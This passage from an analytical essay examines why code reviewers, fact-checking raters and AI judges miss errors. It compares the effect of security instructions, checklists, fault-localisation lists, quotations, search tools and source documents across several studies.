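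The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first got no special instruction. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. This is weaker than a warning, because participants weren't told that the code contained a flaw. The other two groups got the same instruction plus a checklist. The third group's checklist had 22 questions, two of which concerned the planted flaws. The researchers had shortened it from a 78-item list by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance for web developers. The fourth group got only the seven questions relevant to this code. The researchers asked participants to work through every item, and the software alerted them to any they had left open.

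| Group | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

For both flaws combined, the hit rate rose from 12% without the instruction to 54% in the other three groups, about four and a half times as high. This is a very large effect, but smaller than the eightfold increase in probability stated in the abstract, because that figure is an odds ratio.

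With the formula for separate groups, the share of MD5 misses that the instruction alone prevented is

(0.61 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.5

For the logging flaw, the share is a little under half. These reviewers received no facts about hashes or log files, so the results suggest that about half of the people who missed the MD5 flaw needed only a request to think about security. If they had received the sentence about MD5 instead, their finding the flaw would have looked like evidence of a knowledge gap.

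### Why the tailored checklist added so little

The same number of people found the logging flaw with the seven-item checklist as with the instruction alone, and only three more found the MD5 flaw. The checklist should have helped much more, because it identified the topics that mattered in this code and narrowed the search. If two of its items still concerned the planted flaws, the share of relevant items rose from 2 in 22 to 2 in 7, which is another 1.7 bits of location leak.

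The study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. For the MD5 flaw, a rough 95% interval for the difference between these two groups runs from 13 percentage points worse with the checklist to 28 points better. This rules out an effect as large as that of the instruction, but the checklist could still have a useful effect.

A few reviewers also read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Of the 76 people who got either version, 32 said it had helped. One hadn't noticed what the program was writing to the log until a checklist item prompted a second look. If the checklist really helped that many people, it is odd that the group as a whole did no better. Perhaps some of them would have found the flaw anyway with a little more reading, or the checklist distracted others from flaws they would otherwise have caught, which would offset its benefit in a comparison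 of groups.

A further reason, specific to the MD5 flaw, is that the checklists consisted of questions, and a question about the strength of a hash algorithm helps only reviewers who can answer it. One reviewer with a checklist was unaware of MD5's weakness and wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." This reviewer had considered the security of the right algorithm and still approved it, which is much stronger evidence of a knowledge gap than a miss by someone who was only checking whether the login worked.

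The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if reviewers learned that MD5 is unsafe, but it does suggest a better order for testing them, with the checklist first and the fact second. Apart from those who ignored the checklist, the 13 people who missed the MD5 flaw despite the tailored checklist are the best candidates for a knowledge gap in the experiment. If the researchers had then told these 13 that MD5 is unsafe, and they had found the flaw, that would have been far stronger evidence of a gap than the same improvement among the 26 who missed it with no instruction.

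### What programmers said about their own misses

Braz and colleagues also asked participants why they had missed each flaw. The uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience (ten mentions). Five answers mentioned a focus on things other than security, and four mentioned wrong assumptions about the code. These answers suggest training as the remedy, but in the experiment one sentence of instruction prevented half of the misses.

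The two results don't directly contradict each other. If the instruction would have led half of the 26 uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5 to notice it, the other 13 might have had a knowledge gap, and reviewers reported such a gap in ten answers.

Because reviewers were assigned to groups at random, the share who didn't know about MD5 should have been about the same in every group. Assuming one mention per person, 10 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (30%) blamed a lack of knowledge for missing the flaw, compared with 7 of the 41 (17%) who got only the security instruction. The numbers are small, and the difference could easily be chance. Still, it is what we would expect if some of the people who blamed ignorance would have found the flaw, or looked it up, if someone had asked them to think about security.

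Such answers call for caution because participants gave them just after reading an explanation of the flaw, and "I didn't know" may mean only that they couldn't have explained it as well. A miss can also have two causes at once. One uninstructed reviewer said they had focused on the structure of the code, not its security, but added about the logging flaw, "Even so, I would probably have missed that one anyways." That answer counts as a focus on other things, though it also describes a second obstacle.

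Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people with code review experience. When asked what they looked for in a review, 9 mentioned security, but when asked about security explicitly, 111 said they always considered it. The challenge they named most often was a lack of training and knowledge, which 44 mentioned. That may be true, but people who overstate how often they think about security probably also understate how often they miss a flaw because they weren't thinking about it.

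Of 28 computer science students who failed to store passwords securely in a laboratory task, 15 said that they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To test this explanation, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up company and hired 43 freelance developers to write similar code under an ordinary contract. Almost none of the freelancers suspected a study. The researchers asked anyone whose code stored passwords in plain text to store them securely. According to Sophos News' *Study throws security shade on freelance and student programmers* (2019), 18 freelancers got this request, and 15 of them had received no security instruction at the start. Real work for a client was evidently not enough to make people think of security. A number of freelancers said afterwards that they would store passwords securely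 even without an instruction, although they had just submitted insecure code.

### Prompts that send people to look up the fact

Programmers' success after a prompt that contains no facts is weaker evidence that they already knew what they needed if they could look it up, as they could in the password studies.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, had 40 students write registration code. Only 2 of the 20 students without a security instruction attempted secure password storage, compared with 14 of the 20 who got one. Twelve of those 14 achieved some level of security, and every secure solution involved copying and pasting code. We can't tell how many of the 12 could have explained beforehand what a salt is, because the instruction gave them a reason to search and they may have learned it that way.

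Code reviewers can also look up facts they lack. One participant in the checklist experiment searched Google during the review for how strong MD5 was. This person may well have had a knowledge gap, but would count as someone who recovered without being given the fact. AI assistants make such gaps even easier to fill. In the freelance experiment by Yardim and colleagues, developers encouraged to use AI tools while focusing on security wrote more secure code than developers who used no AI. To measure what evaluators already know, an experimenter has to block these sources or record their use. An employer may not care whether a reviewer remembers facts or reliably looks them up.

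The effect of prompting developers for security is well established. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the freelance experiment but announced it as an academic study. Five of 21 developers wrote secure code without a security instruction, and 15 of 22 did with one. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelancers to review snippets of password-storage code rather than write it. Almost half wanted to release the insecure snippets, though prompting them for security significantly raised their awareness of it.

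Real knowledge gaps show up where a prompt no longer helps. By the end of the 2019 field study, all 43 freelancers had done something to protect the passwords, either at once or after being asked. MacSurfer's *Study shows programmers will take the easy way out* reports that only 12 used bcrypt or PBKDF2, the two methods on its list that count as secure. Ten used MD5, and eight used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key.

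These developers were thinking about password security, knew which part of the program mattered, and had access to the internet. Some may have done the minimum to get paid, but Naiakshina and colleagues also found misconceptions, such as using "encryption" and "hashing" as synonyms and believing that a password is safe once it looks scrambled. Another reminder would do little for someone who believes that. Being able to look things up is not a complete solution either, because people who think they know a secure method have no reason to search for another.

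### The faulty line without an explanation

A pointer shows programmers where to look but not what kind of problem to look for, which is the opposite of a general instruction. The best evidence on pointers comes from debugging. Programmers who are debugging already know that the program has an error and have usually seen it fail, so they have in effect been warned. *Fault localisation* tools supply the pointer by comparing failed runs of the program with successful ones and ranking lines of code by how suspicious they are.

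Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), gave graduate students a debugging tool that ranked suspect lines of code. One bug made a square Tetris block rise when the player tried to rotate it, and the other made a program for reading structured text reject a valid file. The researchers logged which lines the students clicked on in the ranked list. Ten students clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped searching there. The other nine kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average, which suggests that seeing the faulty line was not enough for them to recognize the bug.

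This shows that people can look straight at an error without recognising it, but these students had only a weak hint about where the error was. The faulty line was seventh on the list for Tetris and 83rd for the other program, so a student who clicked on it had no particular reason to believe that it was the faulty one among the many listed. The Tetris line also gave the wrong number of possible orientations for the square, which would be hard to spot without understanding how the rest of the program used that number.

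Later studies differ on how much such lists help. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016) found, with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks, that the lists tended not to make debugging more efficient. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016), objected that the participants were students and that the programs were toys of at most 500 lines, which a programmer can read through.

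Xia and colleagues instead recruited 36 professionals with three to four years of experience and asked each to fix four of 16 real bugs from large open-source projects. One group had a list with the faulty line in the top five, another had a list with it in sixth to tenth place, and the last had no list. The researchers built the lists themselves, so the results show what an accurate tool could achieve but don't measure the accuracy of existing tools.

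| Help | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty line in places 1 to 5 | 47 of 48 | 11 minutes |
| Faulty line in places 6 to 10 | 45 of 48 | 16 minutes |
| No list | 37 of 48 | 26 minutes |

The better list prevented about 90% of the failures, by the same formula as before. The list contained no facts about the bugs, so very few of the failures can have been knowledge gaps.

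In one bug, a mathematical function gave wrong answers because it divided a whole number by two, which in Java discards the remainder, so 5 / 2 gives 2. None of the three people without a list fixed it. One of them correctly guessed that some operation was losing precision, but there were too many operations to tell which. All three people with the better list fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes. One said that the line was second on the list, and that pausing the program there showed a whole number where there should have been a fraction. The programmer who guessed at lost precision evidently knew the relevant fact and had thought of it, but had not found the line where it applied.

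I am cautious about applying this result to code review. Someone debugging can change a line and rerun the failing test to see whether it passes. A reviewer looking at the password function gets no such feedback, because the login works equally well with MD5. Highlighting "MD5" would help a reviewer who had skimmed that line, but probably not one who believes MD5 is a good choice. The fever answer is more like the division bug, because a rater who knows the daily limit for paracetamol may need only a mark beside claim fourteen to do the multiplication.

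### AI reviewers and the description of the code

Documentation can reveal a bug more completely than pointing to the faulty line does, because it may state what the code should do right beside code that does something else. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened by accident. The experimenters planted one bug in each of five short Python functions and had Claude, a model from the same family that had written the code, review them. The first set contained textbook bugs, such as a leap-year rule that mishandled century years. The experiment was meant to test review without specifications, but it ended up "inadvertently confirming that specifications work".

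The experimenters then wrote a second set with neutral descriptions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function, and the three functions at 100% still contained clues in the code to what it was meant to do. A third experiment with four AI reviewers from several companies found the same range. The percentages are unreliable estimates because each experiment used only five functions and no human reviewers, but the range shows how strongly the result can depend on a few words of description.

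In one failure, the function estimated an interest rate between two known values, and the planted bug was in the method of interpolation. In all five runs the reviewing model instead objected that the function assumed sorted data, and declared the implementation correct. If an experimenter supplied the intended method, the model would probably find the bug. But if that method was a requirement specific to this program, finding the bug would not show how much the model knew about interpolation, because it could not have known the method was wrong without being told the requirement.

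## Raters of AI answers who were given evidence, reference answers or tools

Programmers mostly review code in a field they have trained in, whereas people who rate AI answers may have to judge a sentence about algae in lakes and then one about the vitamin C in strawberries. Raters should therefore have more knowledge gaps, and supplying facts should help them more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this by giving separate groups of raters different amounts of the same help.

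### Ten groups of fact-checkers

The raters were online workers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They read sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and judged whether each sentence was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence, with three voting on each.

The help came from an AI assistant that checked the same sentences in stages. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out the most relevant quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority judgment. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

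Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters did better. The main comparison of different kinds of help uses these hard sentences.

Each participant was in one of ten groups of about 72 people. One group got no help. Others saw search results alone, search results with quotations, or various combinations of quotations, reasoning, judgments and confidence, and one saw two of the assistant's outputs that supported opposite verdicts. All ten groups could also search the web.

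The paper's example of the assistant's output is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The search results are pages about berries and vitamins. The quotations include the daily vitamin C requirement for adults, 40 milligrams, and the amount in 100 grams of strawberries, 58.8 milligrams. In the reasoning, the assistant compares the two numbers and concludes that strawberries are a good source, and its judgment is "accurate". Each stage leaves the rater less to do, and by the last the rater only has to agree or disagree.

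| What the raters saw | Accuracy on the hard sentences | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's other numbers. The 45% is a calculation from the rest of its row.)

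Only the quotations produced a significant overall improvement. They prevented about 18% of the wrong ratings, calculated with the formula for separate groups. That figure includes both false alarms and misses, because Jain and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They also counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, so some of the gain may come from raters who would otherwise have chosen that option.

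### Help that includes the verdict

Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgments made raters much more accurate when the assistant was right but much less accurate, and worse than chance, when it was wrong. Also showing the assistant's confidence did not solve the problem, even though that confidence was always low on these sentences.

A recovery after this kind of help is very weak evidence of a knowledge gap, because a rater who corrects a mistake after reading "inaccurate" may have learned something or may just have copied the verdict. The assistant's wrong judgments help distinguish the two, since a rater who understands the evidence should resist them, and many raters didn't.

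An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), had the same result. It showed people ChatGPT's explanations of why a claim was true or false. When the explanation was right, 87% of their answers were right, compared with 61% for people who saw only the claim. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for the claim alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult questions along with an AI's answers. Explanations made people rely more on the answers whether they were right or wrong, while clickable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The difference may arise because a source leaves the reader with some checking to do.

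### Why search results alone added so little

Search results raised accuracy by only 1.4 points in the DeepMind experiment, but Wikipedia passages helped much more in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Their participants judged claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, while people who also got ten passages were right 73% of the time.

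The two studies differed in their comparison groups as well as their claims and participants. Si and colleagues showed their comparison group only the claim, and few people know offhand facts such as how many moons Neptune has. The group's accuracy was 59%, only a little better than guessing, since half of the claims were true. DeepMind's unassisted raters could look things up, so providing search results added little that raters couldn't have found themselves.

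The same fact can therefore seem essential when raters have nothing else but almost useless when they have their usual tools. The comparison among raters with their usual tools is the better guide to whether preparing evidence is worthwhile.

People in the experiment by Si and colleagues were wrong about a quarter of the time even when they had the passages. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, so missing evidence explains some of these errors. But the passages averaged 188 words each, and checking any claim required at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia, so people could easily have overlooked a sentence or failed to combine it with another.

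### Quotations as pointers

The quotations in the DeepMind study contained almost nothing that the search-results group lacked, because the assistant had copied them word for word from the snippets in its search results, which both groups could open. The difference between 68.7% and 73.3% therefore mostly reflects the value of choosing the passages. Choosing a passage works like a pointer, except that it marks a place in the evidence instead of in the work.

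The direct comparison between these two groups was not statistically significant, so the benefit of choosing could be smaller than it looks. Time spent is unlikely to explain the benefit, because raters who saw only search results took longer over each sentence than any other group and gained almost nothing from it.

A choice of quotations can also reveal a verdict. The assistant's quotations came from a run that had reached the majority judgment, and the run's reasoning had to cite all of them. If every quotation contradicts the sentence, a rater can guess what the assistant concluded. The choice of passage may also have influenced the labels in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), where two annotators relabelled 50 claims after receiving the passage behind each original label. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. The original labels may have been right,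 but the agreement doesn't show that the annotators would have reached the same verdicts if they had needed to find the evidence themselves.

In the DeepMind study, this leak of the assistant's verdict seems to have done little harm. Raters with quotations were right on 64.0% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong, slightly more than raters without help. If they had mostly been guessing the assistant's verdict from its choice of quotations and adopting it, they should have done worse on these sentences. More likely, the quotations gave raters relevant facts, and they drew their own conclusions.

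### Practised raters no longer needed the evidence

In a later wave of the experiment, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Without help, the workers were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and showing workers everything, including judgments and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

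Accuracy rose with practice by about as much as it had with the quotations, but practice is very unlikely to have taught the raters the missing facts. The sentences came from Gemini's answers to whatever people had asked it, and a typical rater saw only a few dozen of the 1,918, so few raters could have seen the same sentence often. They probably got better at searching and at judging sources. They may also have learned the rating rules, under which one inaccurate claim made the whole sentence inaccurate. Alternatively, the more accurate raters may have been more likely to return, which could explain the rise even if no one learned anything.

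If practice is the explanation, the quotations that corrected inexperienced raters did supply missing facts, but the raters' lasting problem was a lack of skill in finding facts. An inexperienced rater and a practised one may both start without knowing the relevant fact. The practised rater looks it up, while the inexperienced one doesn't, or looks in the wrong place, and is left with a wrong rating. Training in how to search would therefore fix more future errors than any particular quotation.

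Effort may also have played a part. The researchers offered another group without help a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, but on the sentences that the assistant got wrong it rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant increase. With the bonus, the advantage of the quotations also shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant. This is weak evidence that some raters could have found the necessary facts but had not tried hard enough.

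### Reference answers shown after the first score

All of these groups got their help before giving a verdict. A before-and-after design can also show which raters changed their minds, if the researchers keep both verdicts.

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such a design to evaluate AI-written plans for ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Experts in language technology scored each plan from 1 to 5 on importance, consistency with the rest of the research, and soundness. After submitting these scores, they saw a reference plan taken from the published paper for the first time, and could adjust their scores if they noticed anything they had overlooked.

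Zhao and colleagues chose this order to make the experts read the AI's plan carefully and to avoid penalising a good plan just for differing from the reference. The order also tests recovered detection. The final data cover 100 plans from each of 18 AI models, with three scores per plan, which allows 5,400 comparisons of scores before and after the experts saw the reference. But the paper doesn't report how many scores changed, or in which direction. Anyone running a similar evaluation could collect this information with almost no extra work by saving the first scores.

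An expert's score can drop after seeing the reference for reasons other than a knowledge gap. Suppose an expert lowers a soundness score after seeing that the reference includes a comparison missing from the AI's plan. A specialist probably already knew that such comparisons matter, so the expert seems to have had the knowledge but not used it. The expert may also have lowered the score only because the two plans differ. An experimenter could check for this by sometimes supplying an equally good reference that takes a different approach and seeing whether scores still fall.

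### Flaws revealed after the choice

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) report how reviewers responded once they knew the answer. The researchers collected designs for machine-learning experiments from published papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. Each altered design can therefore be compared with its original, which lacks the planted flaw.

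To check that the planted flaws were real, the researchers had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs of designs, one reviewer per pair. Reviewers knew that one design in each pair had a planted flaw, and the differences between the two were highlighted. They chose the sounder design or answered "unclear". The researchers then revealed which design was flawed and why, and the reviewers judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to make that design worse.

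| First choice | Pairs | Accepted the flaw | Called it ambiguous | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Flawed design | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 73 reviews that had favoured the flawed design, 46 (63%) ended with the reviewer accepting that the flaw was there. These reviewers already had a warning and a pointer when they made their first choice, so neither can explain the change. They had also presumably read the highlighted passage. The remaining explanations are that they didn't know the relevant fact, knew it but didn't use it, or failed to reason from it to the flaw.

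A knowledge gap is unlikely to explain why reviewers miss some flaws. In the practice example, the flawed design tunes a model's settings on the test data, which inflates its final score. Anyone with graduate training in machine learning should know not to do this. Finding other flaws takes several steps of reasoning about what the experiment is supposed to show, and a reviewer could know every relevant principle and still miss them.

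The reveal also included all of the reasoning and the right answer, so some reviewers may simply have deferred to it. But 13 of the 73 rejected the flaw outright, and they may have been right. Reviewers who objected often considered the altered design a legitimate alternative, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 14% of their benchmark's items are not valid. When an evaluator rejects a supplied explanation, the experimenter has to consider that the planted error may not be an error.

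As in the code review experiment with SQL injection, it would have been more informative if the researchers had first given the raters only a general principle, such as "settings tuned on the test data inflate the score", and asked them to choose again before the reveal. The figures are also weak evidence of how often experts miss such flaws, because the sample was chosen to include many difficult pairs.

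### A tool requires a question

A search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code differs from a supplied fact because the evaluator has to know what to ask. A rater of the fever answer who is given the limit for paracetamol sees it whether or not they doubt the dose, while a rater with a search engine finds it only if they think to look it up. Tools therefore reveal less about where the error is, but they leave much more for the evaluator to do.

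An evaluator that misses an error even with a tool available may well still lack the knowledge needed to catch it. One example is GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 difficult science questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be hard to find online. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average. Experts in the field got 65%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

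If people who don't know an answer guess at random, the share of questions they can really answer is

(0.34 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.12

for the non-experts, and about 0.53 for the experts. The web presumably contained much of the relevant science, but someone who doesn't know which concept a question is about can't search for it, and may not understand the page even after finding it. It would be a mistake to conclude that these people had no knowledge gap because they had the internet.

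These results also depend on the tools available at the time. AI models have improved a lot on GPQA since 2023, and a non-expert with a current AI assistant would probably do much better, because they could give it the whole question. But a tool that returns an answer instead of a source brings back the problem of deference, since the person may get the question right without understanding it any better.

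### Searches that raised belief in false news

Experimenters check the facts they supply, but a tool can return false information, which may make an evaluator less accurate. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this effect in five experiments on recent news articles, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Professional fact-checkers rated the articles to establish which were false or misleading.

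In one of the experiments, about 1,000 people rated a false or misleading article, then searched online and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called the article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their rating to true. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% changed to false or misleading. Searching did more harm than good, but it would look mildly helpful if we counted only the 5.8% who corrected their mistake.

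Some of these changes may come only from rating an article a second time, but two of the other experiments compared separate groups. In one, encouraging people to search raised the probability that they rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, and in the other, requiring them to search raised it by 10.7 points.

In the last experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what people searched for and what Google returned. When people pasted in the article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news source in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the difference arose because the results included the original article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when it was excluded.

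One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable source 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so people who copied it from the article they were checking mostly found pages by people who believed the story.

The quality of the search results seems to matter a great deal. People who saw only very reliable sources were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched, so good sources prevented the harm but had no measurable benefit. Aslett and colleagues didn't assign the quality of the results at random, though, and people who search badly may also be easier to fool.

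Searching sometimes helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the web, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them. The subject alone doesn't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues also tested articles about COVID-19, and searching increased belief in the false ones.

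### What a log of searches reveals

Tools have an advantage over supplied facts because a record of what evaluators typed can help explain their misses. For example, if the rater of the fever answer has a search engine and still gives full marks, the record of their searches can help explain why.

| What the log contains | Likely reason for the miss | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No searches | The rater skimmed claim fourteen or saw no reason to doubt it | Whether the rater knew the limit for paracetamol |
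| A search for "how to treat a fever at home" | The rater checked the general advice but not the dose | Whether the rater knew the limit |
| A search for the maximum dose, leading to a page that gives 4 grams a day | The rater did not work out that 2 grams every six hours makes 8 | Whether the rater read the page properly |
| A search for the maximum dose, leading to a page with a wrong figure | The tool misinformed the rater | Whether the rater would have believed the right figure |

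The log is also useful when the rater succeeds. A rater who looks up the maximum dose and then rejects claim fourteen probably didn't know the limit, or wasn't sure of it. The verdict alone doesn't distinguish this rater from one who knew the limit by heart. The programmer who searched for MD5's strength during a code review is a similar case.

A search log is not a reliable measure of what a rater knew. Careful raters also look up things they know, and raters who feel certain don't search, whether they are right or wrong.

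### Checking AI-written code by running it

Some tools reveal facts about the work itself. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, had 17 people, mostly students, check code suggestions from an AI. Eight of them used an editor that continuously displayed the program's values next to the lines that computed them. The other nine had a button to run the code and could add commands to print any value. Both groups could get the same information, but the display made it much easier.

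One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a piece of text, breaking ties alphabetically. None of the five AI suggestions did this correctly. Three of the nine people without the display accepted a suggestion that handled ties wrongly, while nobody with the display did. In a second task, three people without the display ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. With so few participants, neither difference was significant.

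The three people who accepted wrong code had all received the rule about ties, so they were not missing that fact. One never ran the code. The other two tested only one suggestion, on the example provided, and didn't notice that the example contained a tie. One of these two also trusted an incorrect comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. They didn't know that two pairs had the same count, but they could have found out by printing one more value.

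Five of the eight people with the display found the problem from these intermediate values. Nobody had to think to check for a tie, because both counts were already on the screen. The display partly served as a supplied fact, and it also showed the values beside the relevant code. If the researchers had tested only the people with the run button, they could have concluded that access to the program's values was not enough to expose the error, when the obstacle for some of them was deciding which value to look at.

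## AI judges run with and without the source material

An AI judge can review the same work twice, first without the missing fact and then with it. The first review doesn't influence the second, because the judge starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Comparing the two reviews shows which errors the judge caught only when it had the fact. A person's second review is influenced by the first, and they may defend their earlier verdict. Using separate groups of people avoids that problem, but it can't show which individuals who missed an error would have caught it with the fact.

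Models choose their words partly at random, so a judge's answers still vary a little from run to run. It may find an error on a rerun that it missed the first time, even with nothing added. Experimenters can measure this variation by repeating each condition, but repetition doesn't expose a consistent mistake. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that were highly consistent on retesting (above 0.95) but had a severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers swayed their verdicts.

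### A judge that cannot see the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran this comparison on seven public datasets for the company Hosho. In one of their examples, a user asked what people typically pay to add a second floor to a house. The AI system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell, even though one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the price range.

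Like the code reviewer without the specification, this judge was missing a document, so its recovery when given the passages does not show that it lacked background knowledge. Even a builder who knew every price would have had to read the passages to notice the error.

The clearest results come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims judged correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

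Three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the document. But a more capable model mainly has more knowledge and better reasoning, and neither reveals what an unseen document says. General knowledge helps only when a claim is false or implausible regardless of the document, which may be why the judges did slightly better than guessing.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the document, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims, down from 43% without it. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795, so its hit rate must have risen from about 58% to 74%.

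On a set of news summaries, giving the judge the source article helped only by reducing false alarms. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With it, the judge flagged slightly fewer of the wrong sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. An experimenter who counted only recovered errors would have concluded that the article didn't help.

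Giving judges the source did not always help much. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700 when they checked summaries of long documents, and from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues. These judges had the material they needed but apparently couldn't use it.

### Wrong, diluted and shortened documents

A source might improve a judge's hit rate regardless of what it contains, for example because having any document to compare with the answer could make the judge object more often. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the errors. They replaced the source with one of similar length from a different item of the same kind.

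| What the judge saw | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The answer and another item's source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The answer and its true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

(The false alarms are so numerous partly because the researchers ran the judge three times and counted every complaint from any run.)

By the formula for separate groups, the true source prevented 80% of the misses and the wrong source prevented 39%, so about half of the apparent recovery needed no relevant fact. The false alarms show that the judge flagged more text of every kind when given the wrong source, and some of that text happened to contain errors.

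False alarms also do damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, models revised 1,080 of their own responses using complaints from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise but given no complaints, the share rose to 87%.

Adding irrelevant documents to the true source did little harm. The judge still found 90.3% of the errors with two added, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. Shortening the source also made little difference. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, down from 92.7% with the full source, and its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

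The reverse test removed those sentences and supplied the rest of the source. The judge still found 87.0% of the errors, but false alarms nearly tripled. A judge that can't find support for anything will flag correct claims as well as false ones, so the share of errors it finds gives little sign that the evidence is missing.

### Content or pointing

These results suggest that the source helped mainly through its content rather than by pointing to the error. This is an interpretation, because Kumar and colleagues never tested the effect of pointing to the error alone, such as by marking the faulty sentence without providing the source.

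One reason to believe this is that the source covered the correct claims as well as the wrong ones. Even the shortened version included sentences for every claim, so the judge couldn't tell from the selection which claim was wrong. The shortening did make the relevant parts easier to find, but the judge evidently had little trouble finding them anyway, since it found no more errors when the other 89% of the source was gone. Human raters may need more help finding the relevant parts, as the DeepMind experiment with quotations suggests.

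The types of error that the source helped the judge catch also fit this explanation. Before scoring, the researchers sorted 49 error types by how much of the evidence for the error lay outside the work under review. The source raised the hit rate by 21 percentage points on average when all the evidence was outside the work, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence was inside. If the source had merely made the judge more careful, it should have helped with both. The pattern is weaker without two sets of translations, on which the judge did worse when it saw the original text.

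### When a quotation counts as a hit

The RAGTruth hit rates above depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. A strict rule counted a hit whenever the judge quoted text that overlapped with the error. Under this rule, on a larger sample with 562 errors, the judge's hit rate was 95% without the source and 92% with it. That would leave almost no misses to recover.

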